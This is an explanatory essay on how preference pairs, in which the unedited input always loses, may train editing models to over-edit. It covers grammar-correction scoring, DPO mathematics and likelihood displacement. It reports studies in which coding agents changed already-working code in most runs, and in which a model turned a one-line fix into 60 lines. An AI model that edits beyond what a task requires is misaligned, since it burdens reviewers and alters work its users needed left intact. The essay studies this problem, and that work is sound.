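# Preference data in which the unchanged input always loses, and the over-editing it may teach

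## What are preference pairs, and what counts as leaving the input unchanged?

An editing model takes an existing text or program and returns a revised version. Examples include grammar correctors, rewriting assistants, systems that polish machine translations, and coding tools that repair bugs. Most are now large language models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers often train editing models on comparisons between a better and a worse output, and in some data sets the worse output is always the unchanged input.

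Suppose a user hands a grammar corrector two sentences:

- She go to the library every Tuesday.
- He has lived in Leeds since 2010.

The first sentence has one error, "go" for "goes", and the second has none. The model can edit each sentence or return it unchanged, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | The model changes it | The model returns it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| "She go to the library every Tuesday." (needs an edit) | Needed edit made (true positive) | Needed edit missed (false negative) |
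| "He has lived in Leeds since 2010." (already correct) | Correct text changed (false positive) | Correct text left alone (true negative) |

Researchers in grammar correction usually score a system by its edits. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) describes how one common tool, ERRANT, does this. It extracts the edits that turn the original into the model's output and those that turn it into a human correction, then compares the two lists. An edit on both lists is a true positive, one that only the model made is a false positive, and one that only the human made is a false negative. These counts are used to calculate precision (the share of the model's edits that were right) and recall (the share of the needed edits that the model made). A combined score, F0.5, treats precision as twice as important as recall. A corrector with precision 0.8 and recall 0.4 gets an F0.5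 of about 0.67, while one with the figures swapped gets 0.44. Precision gets more weight because a corrector should suggest a change only when it is quite sure, so the field's usual scoring rule already treats a needless change as worse than a missed error.

Some edits can be counted in more than one cell. In an example from *CLEME* (2023), which proposes a rival scoring method, the input reads "It has improved compared for the last century" and the system replaces "for" with "between", where "to" or "with" would have been right. ERRANT counts two errors, a wrong edit and a missed correction. CLEME counts only the wrong edit, on the ground that the system attempted a correction.

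True negatives, in the bottom right cell of the table, enter neither precision nor recall, so a corrector gets no direct credit for leaving a thousand correct sentences alone. CLEME does count true negatives, which makes it possible to calculate plain accuracy. As the survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains, Felice and Briscoe's I-measure compares a system with a baseline that outputs every source sentence unchanged. The baseline scores zero, and a negative score means that the system made the text worse overall. F0.5 has no negative values, so it can't show that a user would have been better off without the corrector.

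### What "unchanged" means, and two ways to edit too much

A no-change output is an output identical to the input that the model was asked to edit. For a sentence, a program can check this by comparing the two strings. Code needs a looser rule. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) study coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run programs and edit a code base with little supervision. They count an agent as having abstained if its patch (the set of changes it submits) changes nothing except comments, documentation and tests.

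A missing answer is different from a decision to leave the input unchanged. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), another test of coding agents, keeps a separate category for runs that timed out before the agent submitted anything. This seems right, because an agent that ran out of time has not judged the code to be correct, and counting the run as restraint would give it undeserved credit.

Over-editing means changing more than the task requires, which includes making any change to an input that needed none. In grammar correction and in the post-editing of translations (correcting a machine's draft), it is usually called over-correction. Both terms cover two failures that are easy to confuse.

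One form of over-editing is changing too much when a fix is needed. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) uses the term in this narrower sense, for a working repair that changes more code than the minimal fix requires. Its opening example is a Python function with a one-line boundary error. Changing that line is enough to pass all five of the task's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks and handling for missing values. Its version also passed all five tests, but a reviewer would have to read 60 new lines instead of one.

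The other failure is to change something when no fix is needed, as when a corrector rewrites the sentence about Leeds. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by giving coding agents reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed. The agents should have left the working code alone, but they made undesirable changes in 35 to 65% of cases. *Confident and Wrong* reports the same kind of test, with 50 runs for each of four models, and all four edited correct code in most runs. Gloaguen and colleagues use "action bias" for the tendency to act even when inaction would be appropriate. They call the opposite error, failing to repair code that needs it, "over-abstention". Any cure for action bias has to take over-abstention into account, since a model that never edited anything would have no action bias but would be useless.

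Over-editing is easier to measure when the input is already correct, because the right number of edits is zero. When the input needs repair, a researcher must know how small the repair could have been before calling it too large. Zhu and colleagues plant the bugs themselves in working programs, so they know that the minimal fix is to undo the planted change.

Teaching a model to make smaller repairs requires pairs in which a small fix beats a large one, but both of those outputs change the input. To learn to leave correct text alone, the model also needs pairs in which the unchanged input beats an edit. A data set could contain thousands of pairs of the first kind and none of the second, and a model trained on it could in principle fix real bugs with small changes but still edit programs that already work.

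### From imitation to comparison

Developers start with a model trained to continue text from the web and other sources, then train it further in stages. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes the usual sequence.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first, and it teaches the model to imitate good answers. The developer supplies a prompt with a good answer, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of that answer, given the tokens before it. For a grammar corrector, the prompt would contain "She go to the library every Tuesday" and the answer would be the corrected sentence. A sentence that needs no correction also fits this format, because the answer is the same sentence.

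Imitation trains a model on examples of what to write, but not on examples of what to avoid. Preference training provides both through preference pairs. A preference pair is two outputs for the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse). The labels may come from a person or another model, and each applies to a whole output. Lambert stresses that this differs from fine-tuning, which works token by token.

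One way to use such pairs is to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, its score. To get from "A is better than B" to numbers, developers normally rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, such as matches between teams. Write s(A) and s(B) for the two scores. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that A beats B as

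P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and how a reward model scores a no-change output depends on the comparisons it was trained on.

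Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the labels. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)).

The loss shrinks as the chosen output's score rises relative to the rejected one's, but it never reaches zero, so a larger gap always lowers the loss slightly.

The reward model then serves as a judge in reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process can go badly wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and the language model may drift towards odd outputs that happen to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The goal becomes to maximise

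average score − β · KL(current model, starting model).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty keeps the model among outputs that the reward model can judge accurately and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, most training from human preferences still used this penalty in 2026, although many recipes for reasoning models had dropped it. Those recipes often take their reward from an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct, and use no preference pairs at that stage.

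### Direct Preference Optimization

The method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, DPO for short, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. They started from the penalised objective above and worked out what the best possible model would look like for any given set of scores. They then turned the equation round, so that it expresses the scores in terms of the model. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the score of an output y comes out as

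β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to y for that prompt, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. An output that has become more likely since the start has a positive score, and one that has become less likely has a negative score. The leftover term is the same for both outputs in a pair, and since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, it cancels. Putting these scores into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

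loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ).

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626 with β at 0.1. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen output up and that of the rejected output down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

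The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, though. Lambert points out that in practice the probabilities of both often fall, with the rejected output's falling further, and that the lost probability may go to outputs that appear nowhere in the data. Researchers do not yet understand well how this affects a model's behaviour.

### The pair that shows when to leave text alone

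The two sentences from the beginning make very different preference pairs. For the faulty one, the chosen output is "She goes to the library every Tuesday" and a natural rejected output is the unchanged input, "She go to the library every Tuesday", which should lose because it leaves the error in place.

When the input sentence is already correct, the chosen output must instead be the unchanged input, and the rejected output must be an unnecessary edit. This is called a no-change pair. For the input "He has lived in Leeds since 2010", the chosen output is the same sentence, and the rejected output could be "He has been living in Leeds since 2010", which is good English but no improvement.

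No-change pairs take extra work to make, because a person or a program has to produce the unnecessary edit. If the correct sentence is on both sides, DPO learns nothing from the pair. The two terms inside the loss are equal, so the loss stays at 0.693 whatever the model does, and the upward and downward pushes cancel. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) built preference pairs from machine translations and the versions that human editors had corrected. Where an editor had changed nothing, the two sides were identical, so a model could not prefer one to the other. The paper kept these cases for training, since methods with an imitation term can still learn from them, but left them out when analysing which version the models preferred. Comparing two identical strings loses the editor's judgement that the translation was already good enough.

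One-sided edit data is preference data in which the rejected example is always the unchanged input. This happens when the people making the data only pair each original with an improved version. Every label may be correct, as it is for the sentence about the library, but the data contains no examples of when the unchanged input should win. A model trained on these pairs may learn that any change is better than none.

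## Where does the untouched input always end up as the rejected example?

One-sided edit data usually comes from a shortcut in collecting preferences. Developers rarely intend to teach a model that leaving a text alone is wrong. Normally someone has to read two outputs and pick the better one. A person who corrects a text has in effect already picked the correction, so a developer can label it "chosen" and the original "rejected" without a separate comparison.

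Berger and colleagues spell out this reasoning for translation. Publishers often have editors correct machine translations, then print the corrected text, or post-edit, and usually discard the machine's version. Berger's group kept both. Ordinary preference data comes from judging two texts that already exist, but an editor writes the post-edit to improve on the machine's version, so the preference for the post-edit holds "by construction".

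### Why an edit makes a convenient label

The main attraction of using the untouched input as the rejected example is that it costs less than having people compare outputs. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured the cost of human comparison for code. Three developers judged each pair of programs, each spending 7.8 minutes on average, which comes to about $6.10 a pair at California's minimum wage. Their majority verdict scored 85% on identifying the program that worked correctly, but only 60% on identifying the more secure one.

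Old and new versions of code, on the other hand, are plentiful. Programmers save their work as commits, each of which records a change and a short message about it. Liu's group took 22,469 Python commits and treated the later version as the better one, reasoning that software tends to improve as people work on it.

Edits may also give clearer comparisons. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) argue in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* that two separately written answers can differ in many ways and both be bad, so a choice between them is hard to interpret. An edited text shares most of its content with the original, which makes it easier to see what the editor objected to. They paid 18 trained writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by three language models. In the resulting dataset, LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), each edited paragraph is implicitly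 labelled as better than its original.

They also checked that label, which few builders do. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of a paragraph they had not seen before: the original, one edited by another writer, and one edited by a language model. The writer's version came first in 65% of 600 rankings, and the original came last in 60%. In the other 40%, the original beat at least one edited version, though that may have been the model's rather than the writer's. The label therefore seems right on average but much less reliable for any single paragraph.

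### What happens to texts that needed no edit

When an editor leaves a translation unchanged, the two sides of the pair are identical, so the pair doesn't record that the editor approved the original. Such pairs were common in the data that Berger and colleagues used. Editors had left 5,263 of the 9,290 English-Russian training examples unchanged (56.7%), compared with 448 of 7,000 for English-German (6.4%). The Russian examples were software texts that Microsoft's own translation system had produced, while the German ones came from Wikipedia and a different translation system.

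Setting aside the untouched examples leaves 4,027 Russian and 6,552 German preference pairs, and the machine's version is the rejected one in all of them. In more than half of the Russian examples, the editors judged the machine's version good enough, but none of those judgments are recorded as comparisons. I expect more such judgments to be lost as translation systems improve, because editors will have less to correct.

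In code data, quality filters remove these cases. In Commit-Instruct, Liu and colleagues' method for commits, the large language model Llama 3 70B reads each commit, explains the change and judges whether it clearly improves the code. If it does, the model rewrites the old and new versions as a tidy training pair. The model rejected 8.1% of the commits. One of these stopped a program from crashing when a package was missing, which the model classed as a minor change. Dropping doubtful commits makes sense if the aim is clean labels, but they are also the closest examples in the data of cases where the old version could have stayed.

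A companion method, Critic-Evol, discards more data. A small model drafted solutions to 50,661 programming tasks, and the large model reviewed them. The large model revised 82.1% of the drafts, and each of these became a pair with the draft as the rejected example. It judged the other 17.9%, about 9,000 drafts, to be good enough, and they produced no pairs. A draft could also be rejected without being faulty. In one example from the paper, the reviewer notes that a word-counting function correctly does what the task asks, then rewrites it to be shorter and more efficient, so the working function becomes the rejected example.

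Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a similar cut in *HelpSteer3*, Nvidia's data set of chatbot answers. One group of annotators commented on the answers, and another edited them to address the comments. The researchers didn't send the editors answers that most annotators found "perfectly helpful", because nobody could meaningfully improve them. They also deleted any remaining comment that opened by calling an answer perfectly helpful, since it contained no suggestion.

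LAMP had no such cases because the writers' job was to edit, and they edited even the paragraphs they admired. Paragraphs with an initial quality score of 10 out of 10 received 2.4 edits on average, compared with 10.2 for those that scored 2. Some of this editing probably reflects personal taste. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two made about six.

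### Revised answers from chatbots

Chatbot developers often have a person or a model revise an answer, but they use the revisions in different ways. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes CLAIR, a procedure in which the model being trained answers a prompt and a second, generally stronger model improves the answer while keeping most of it intact. CLAIR always labels the revision as the chosen output and the original answer as the rejected one.

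*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators compared answers from two different models and then, for some prompts, improved the winner, either by hand or by giving a model feedback. This produced a three-way ranking, with the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer third. The data is less lopsided than CLAIR's because the unedited winner beats the other model's answer. But it always loses to its own edited version, so the ranking has no example of an edit that made an answer worse.

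Meta also trained only on pairs whose preferred answer annotators had rated "better" or "significantly better", and discarded samples with similar responses. If the same rule applied to edited answers, it would have removed pairs in which the original was so good that the annotator could only touch it up.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic method in which a model revises its own answers, but the revisions are not paired with the originals as preference data. Anthropic gave the model prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, then asked it to criticize and rewrite its answer to each one four times. The revisions became training examples for the model to imitate. For the preference stage, the newly trained model wrote two fresh answers to each prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a written principle, so either answer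 could win.

The revision stage is still somewhat one-sided. The request for criticism tells the model to identify specific ways in which its answer is harmful, which implies that there are some. Bai and colleagues found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, even from their largest model. Scores for harmlessness rose with each revision, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. A model that imitates these revisions may pick up their excesses, but its training data presents them only as direct answers to a user, not as edits of an earlier draft.

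### Is the original in the prompt?

Whether the prompt contains the original strongly affects what a model can learn from an edited pair. Suppose the prompt is "Correct this sentence: She go to the library every Tuesday." The rejected output repeats the sentence, and the chosen output changes "go" to "goes". If every pair in the data looks like this, a model can rank them all correctly with the rule "do not copy", without learning any grammar.

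Now suppose the prompt is a German sentence to translate, and the two outputs are the same English sentences as before. The prompt contains no English to copy, so the crude rule doesn't help. The model can only learn from how the outputs differ as English, so it learns about style or correctness.

Berger and colleagues trained a model to translate, using prompts that contained an instruction and the English source. The preferred translations were post-edits, and the rejected ones were the machine translations from other systems that had been edited. Before training, the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the machine translation in 57.8% of the German test pairs, and after imitation training followed by preference training, it did so in 69.9%. Training moved the model towards writing like an editor but taught it nothing about whether to edit, because the prompt contained no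 translation to edit. If a developer added the machine translation to the prompt to train a post-editing model, the same pairs would teach the model not to copy its input, because the rejected output would always be the translation in the prompt.

HelpSteer3 is the clearest case in which the prompt contains the original, and its builders deliberately trained against copying. Earlier systems for paraphrase and simplification often returned the input sentence almost unchanged, because most words in a good rewrite also appear in the original and repeating them is a safe guess. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a modern language model, which they trained by imitation to edit an answer, given the user's question, the answer and the annotators' comments. The model returned the answer unchanged in a substantial fraction of cases, although the human editors had never done so. The builders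 suspect imitation training caused this, because it works token by token and human edits keep most of the early tokens.

To correct this, they built preference pairs in which the chosen output is a good edit. In half of the pairs, the rejected output is an exact copy of the original answer, and in the other half it is an edit that ignored the comments. The second half matters because a model that made random changes would get those pairs wrong. The comments also help, since they always point to something that needs fixing, which makes copying a mistake. The data lacks pairs in which the comments contain no criticism and the unchanged answer is the chosen output. A model could therefore learn to act on comments, as intended, or learn that an editor must always produce something new, since the pairs are consistent with both.

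| Data | Chosen | Rejected | Is the original in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, Berger and colleagues | Post-edit | Raw machine translation | No |
| LAMP, Chakrabarty and colleagues | Paragraph edited by a writer | AI-written paragraph | No, when used to train a reward model |
| Commit-Instruct, Liu and colleagues | Code after the commit | Code before the commit | Only as one of two unlabeled candidates |
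| CLAIR, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* | Revision by another model | The trained model's own answer | No |
| Edited answers in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Edited answer | The same answer before editing | No |
| HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues | Edit that follows the comments | Copy of the answer, or an edit that ignores the comments | Yes |

### How a reward model can carry the preference into editing

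A reward model can turn a preference for a style into a preference for editing. A reward model trained on finished texts isn't shown which text came first, so it learns to give higher scores to the traits of edited text. Nothing in this training directly penalises copying. But a developer may then use the reward model to train an editing model or select its outputs, and the editing model's prompt does contain the original. Every draft that lacks the favoured traits now scores below a revision that has them, so training or selection favours changing the draft.

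The model that Liu and colleagues trained on code pairs could be used this way. It reads a task description, two programs and a criterion such as conciseness, then picks the program that better meets the criterion. It sees each pair in both orders during training, so a program's position doesn't indicate whether it is the better one. If a team used this model to decide whether to accept a patch to working code, one of the two programs would be the existing code. If the criterion were conciseness, the model would pick the more concise program, but it couldn't indicate that the existing code was already concise enough to leave alone.

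In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on an enlarged version of their LAMP corpus, with 1,282 pairs. They also trained language models to edit by imitating the writers' recorded edits. Given a first draft, an editing model produced 20 revisions, and the reward model scored them all. The researchers discarded any revision that scored below the draft and kept the highest-scoring one that remained.

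Nine professional writers then ranked the results, and their rankings gave no sign that editing was the wrong choice overall. The top-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, a randomly chosen revision 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. But the drafts came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and the writers generally found such prose in need of work. The procedure offers less protection to a draft that is already excellent. That draft is kept only if none of the 20 revisions outscores it, and the model that scores them was trained on pairs in which the original always lost. Even if all 20 revisions were slightly worse, random error in the scores could put one of them above the draft.

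Training the best-performing reward model on quality scores from 1 to 10 as well as on pairs works against this, because the scores rate some unedited paragraphs as good and others as poor. The model can therefore give a strong original a high score, even though the original loses to its edited version in every training pair.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also undid the writers' edits in the test paragraphs and put them back one at a time. The median score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although the reward model had trained only on paragraphs with no edits or all of them. That gain is small, since an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less. They interpret the rise as sensitivity to small improvements, which may be right, but scores would also rise if the model had learned to reward the look of edited prose,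 whether or not a given edit helped. The test cannot separate these explanations because every edit came from a professional trying to improve the paragraph. Adding needless edits to good paragraphs would separate them, because a reward model that had learned quality should not raise its score for those edits.

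## How can such pairs teach a model that editing is always better?

When the unchanged input always loses, the rule "do not copy" fits the labels as well as a preference for better text does. A short calculation shows how a model could mistakenly learn that rule instead of the preference.

### A bonus for changing anything

Split the score of an output y for an input x into two parts:

score(x, y) = q(x, y) + b · [y ≠ x]

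q is the quality of the output. The bracket equals 1 if the output differs from the input and 0 if it is a copy, so b is a flat bonus for changing the input.

In a one-sided pair the rejected output is x itself, and only the chosen output gets the bonus. The Bradley-Terry loss becomes

loss = −log σ( q(x, chosen) − q(x, x) + b ).

Raising the bonus b lowers this loss on every pair, whatever the qualities are, so no pair limits how large b grows. If the two texts are equally good, the loss is 0.693 with no bonus, 0.313 with a bonus of 1, 0.049 with a bonus of 3 and 0.00005 with a bonus of 10. Adding pairs of two different edits, as HelpSteer3 does, doesn't limit b either, because both edits get the bonus, which cancels, and the pair trains only q.

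*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for any two outputs when one always wins. The Bradley-Terry formula can match a 100% win rate only with an infinite gap between the scores, and the best model then gives the loser a probability of zero, however strong the drift penalty. The paper adds that a small sample can produce a 100% win rate by accident. Judges might prefer one output 80% of the time, but a handful of their verdicts could all favor it. One-sided edit data has a 100% win rate by design. In LAMP, the edited paragraph wins every pair, although writers sometimes ranked an original above an edited version.

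In practice, the bonus always stops growing. The push on b weakens as b grows, from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 at a bonus of 3 in the equal-quality case. Developers also stop training early or penalize large parameter values. For instance, adding 0.005 · b² to the loss would stop the bonus at about 3.4. But without no-change pairs, the size of the bonus depends only on these training settings, which developers choose for other reasons.

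A separate reward model offers some protection, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. Developers regularize it, which keeps its scores finite, so the drift penalty can still limit how far the language model moves from its starting point. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

### Why a sentence left alone teaches nothing

Inputs that editors approve unchanged do nothing to limit the bonus, however many there are, if they are stored as pairs with the same string on both sides. Such a pair gives DPO a gradient of zero, since the upward and downward pushes cancel. A reward model learns nothing from it either, because both outputs get the same score whatever the value of b.

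A tie between two *different* outputs does have an effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that if judges split evenly between two outputs, the best model keeps the odds between them the same as before training. They tested this on translation by adding pairs of translations with nearly equal automatic quality scores. Models trained with these near-ties stayed closer to the starting model, but their translations improved less. Judging that "He has been living in Leeds since 2010" is no better than "He has lived in Leeds since 2010" would therefore restrain an editing model, provided the data contain both sentences.

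### Adding no-change pairs

Now let a share s of the pairs be no-change pairs, in which the input is sound (it needs no edit), the copy wins and an unnecessary edit loses. Suppose also that the model cannot tell sound inputs from flawed ones. With q set aside, the average loss is

loss(b) = −(1 − s) · log σ(b) − s · log σ(−b).

The first term falls as b grows and the second rises, so there is now a best value. Setting the slope to zero gives σ(b) = 1 − s, or

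b = ln( (1 − s) / s ).

The bonus is 2.94 when 5% of the pairs are no-change pairs, 1.39 at 20% and zero at 50%.

To get from the bonus to behaviour, take the best possible model under the drift penalty β. Rafailov and colleagues show that it multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The odds of editing rather than copying therefore grow by a factor of

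e^(b/β) = ( (1 − s) / s )^(1/β).

Chen and colleagues give the same formula for any pair of outputs with a known preference rate.

Suppose the model at first leaves a sound sentence alone 90% of the time, so the odds of an edit are 1 to 9. With β at 1 and 5% no-change pairs, training multiplies these odds by 19. The odds become 19 to 9, so the model leaves the sentence alone only about 32% of the time (9 in 28). With 20% no-change pairs, the odds become 4 to 9, and the model leaves it alone about 69% of the time. With 50%, the odds don't change, and the model stays at 90%.

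A smaller β makes the effect much larger, because 1/β is an exponent. The table gives the chance that the trained model leaves a sound sentence unchanged.

| Share of no-change pairs | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 69% | 36% | almost 0% |
| 40% | 86% | 80% | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not measurements of any model. The last column uses 0.1, a common setting for DPO, but its alarming values describe the best-fitting model, and a real training run usually stops well short of that. The calculation also assumes that the model can't distinguish a correct sentence from a faulty one, which is pessimistic for a modern language model. Only experiments that vary the share of no-change pairs can show how real models respond.

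The formula also predicts the opposite error. If 60% of the pairs are no-change pairs and β is 0.1, a model that at first left a flawed sentence alone only 20% of the time would leave it alone 94% of the time after training, which is severe over-abstention. A model that can't tell flawed sentences from those that need no change can only reduce one error by increasing the other.

### If the model can tell sound text from flawed text

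A more capable model can give the bonus to flawed inputs only. To allow for this, let the bonus depend on the input:

b(x) = a + c · f(x),

where f(x) is 1 for a flawed input and 0 for a sound one. The part a applies to every edit, and c applies only to edits of text that has something wrong with it. An ideal editor would have a large c and no a.

In one-sided data every input is flawed, so f(x) is always 1 and the loss depends only on the sum a + c. Suppose β is 1 and training stops when the sum reaches 3. If c is 3 and a is 0, the model still leaves sound sentences alone 90% of the time. If a is 3 and c is 0, it leaves them alone only 31% of the time. Both models fit the training data equally well, and a test set built the same way would not distinguish them. One-sided data may or may not teach over-editing, depending on how the model generalizes to sound sentences, which never appear as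 inputs in these pairs.

The training procedure can favour one solution over another. If a and c both start at zero, ordinary gradient descent raises them at the same rate, so each ends at 1.5 and the model leaves sound sentences unchanged about 67% of the time.

But errors come in many kinds, which can make the general bonus grow faster. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds and the model must learn a separate c for each. Every pair raises a, but only one in ten raises any particular c, so the general bonus grows ten times as fast as each c and ends at about 2.7 of the total 3. This lowers the figure for sound sentences to 37%. "Not a copy" is an attractive shortcut because it is the same feature in every pair, while the mistakes differ. A model would rely on this shortcut less if it already had a general notion of faulty text before preference training, or if it were trained with an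 optimizer that evens out step sizes across parameters.

Theory gives little reason to expect good behavior on inputs outside the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO has no mechanism to make a good response more likely if the comparisons don't cover it. For a sound input, the good response is an unchanged copy. In one-sided data a copy never wins, and it loses only on flawed inputs, so any harm has to spread from those inputs to sound ones.

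Some spreading does occur. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single DPO step on one pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Unrelated answers hardly changed in probability, but answers similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. The experiment tested similar answers rather than similar inputs, so it makes it plausible, but does not show, that a preference for editing would spread from faulty sentences to correct ones.

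### When the two texts are nearly identical

The calculation so far assumes that training finds the best-fitting scores. But DPO can behave oddly when the chosen and rejected texts share nearly all their words, as they often do with edits.

The loss itself is part of the problem. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can lower the loss by making the rejected output ever less likely, whatever happens to the chosen one. In one example, the chosen output starts with a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one with 0.1. The chosen output can become at most two and a half times as likely, since no probability exceeds 1, but there is no limit to how many times less likely the rejected output can become. With β at 0.1, doubling the chosen output's probability to 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.66. Halving it to 0.2 while cutting the rejected output's probability to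 0.0001 lowers the loss to 0.43, even though the model is now less likely to produce the chosen output.

An earlier theoretical analysis, *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024), likewise found that the loss lowers the probability of rejected outputs faster than it raises the probability of chosen ones. Cho and colleagues then observed this effect in a small language model, Qwen 0.5B, trained for 100 passes over a small sample of chatbot preferences. DPO made both outputs less likely, especially the rejected one, and their combined probability fell.

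That lost probability must move to other outputs, which in ordinary chatbot data could be almost any answer. In one-sided edit data, the rejected output is the copy, so every other output is an edit. If both the copy and the chosen correction become less likely, edits that nobody compared with anything become more likely. DPO could therefore make a model edit more without making it any better at the corrections in its training data. This follows from the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the new edits would be good.

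Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the effect to the drift penalty. They prove that DPO's loss is also the right loss for a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the outputs in the data. If some output outside the data scores at least as high as either output in a pair, the solutions to that problem give both outputs at most 37% of their starting probability. That condition seems easy to meet for a paragraph that an editor could improve in many ways. They propose a different penalty, which in effect raises β for an output as its probability falls.

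### How shared words lose probability

The overlap between the texts adds a second problem. DPO's labels apply to whole outputs, so training lowers the probability of every token in the rejected text, including the good ones. In the pair about the library, the only bad word in the rejected sentence is "go", but DPO also penalizes "library" and "Tuesday", which appear in the chosen sentence too.

The pushes on "She" cancel because it comes before the error and has the same context in both sentences, but the pushes on shared words after the error may not cancel. Suppose the model gives "library" a probability of 0.30 after "She goes to the" and 0.25 after "She go to the", because text with an error is harder to predict. The push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability, so the chosen sentence pushes "library" up with a strength of 0.70 and the rejected sentence pushes it down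 with a strength of 0.75. If the model represents the two contexts in almost the same way, both pushes act on almost the same parameters, and "library" becomes slightly less likely in both sentences. Over a long shared ending, these small losses could outweigh the gain on the corrected word. If the shared words were instead easier to predict after the rejected version, they would become more likely.

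Pal and colleagues (2024) suggested early on that training on pairs that differ by only a few tokens makes the chosen text less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this drop "likelihood displacement" and showed that it occurs even when small models are trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes", which has the opposite meaning, was among the words that gained. The two answers were so alike that making "Never" less likely also made "No" less likely.

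The same thing happened in a more realistic test, when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For most prompts, both outputs in the pair were refusals, one slightly better than the other. Training cut the model's refusal rate on those prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Their measure of similarity compares the model's internal states rather than the words. It adds up the states for each output, giving H⁺ for the chosen and H⁻ for the rejected one, and calculates

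CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²,

the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the first. (CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity.) A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen output's probability. Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of 512 chatbot pairs with different scores, and the ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement perfectly. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

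That result is evidence against the simple claim that pairs differing by only a few words cause trouble. It may not apply to editing, because the pairs came from general chatbot data, where even the closest answers probably differ far more than a sentence and its correction. By the formula, two identical outputs have a CHES score of zero, and no pair can score higher if the vectors H⁺ and H⁻ have the same length. A light edit should therefore score near the top of the range for texts of its size. Several groups agree that similar pairs are the main cause of the problem, but researchers still measure similarity in different ways, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes in its overview of the explanations.

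Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, try to remove the harm without discarding the pairs. Before training, they estimate whether penalizing each rejected token would work against the chosen text, and weaken the penalty where it would. Their method beat standard DPO by an average of 0.97 points over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. As they lowered β, standard DPO got sharply worse while their method kept improving. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model leaves good text unchanged.

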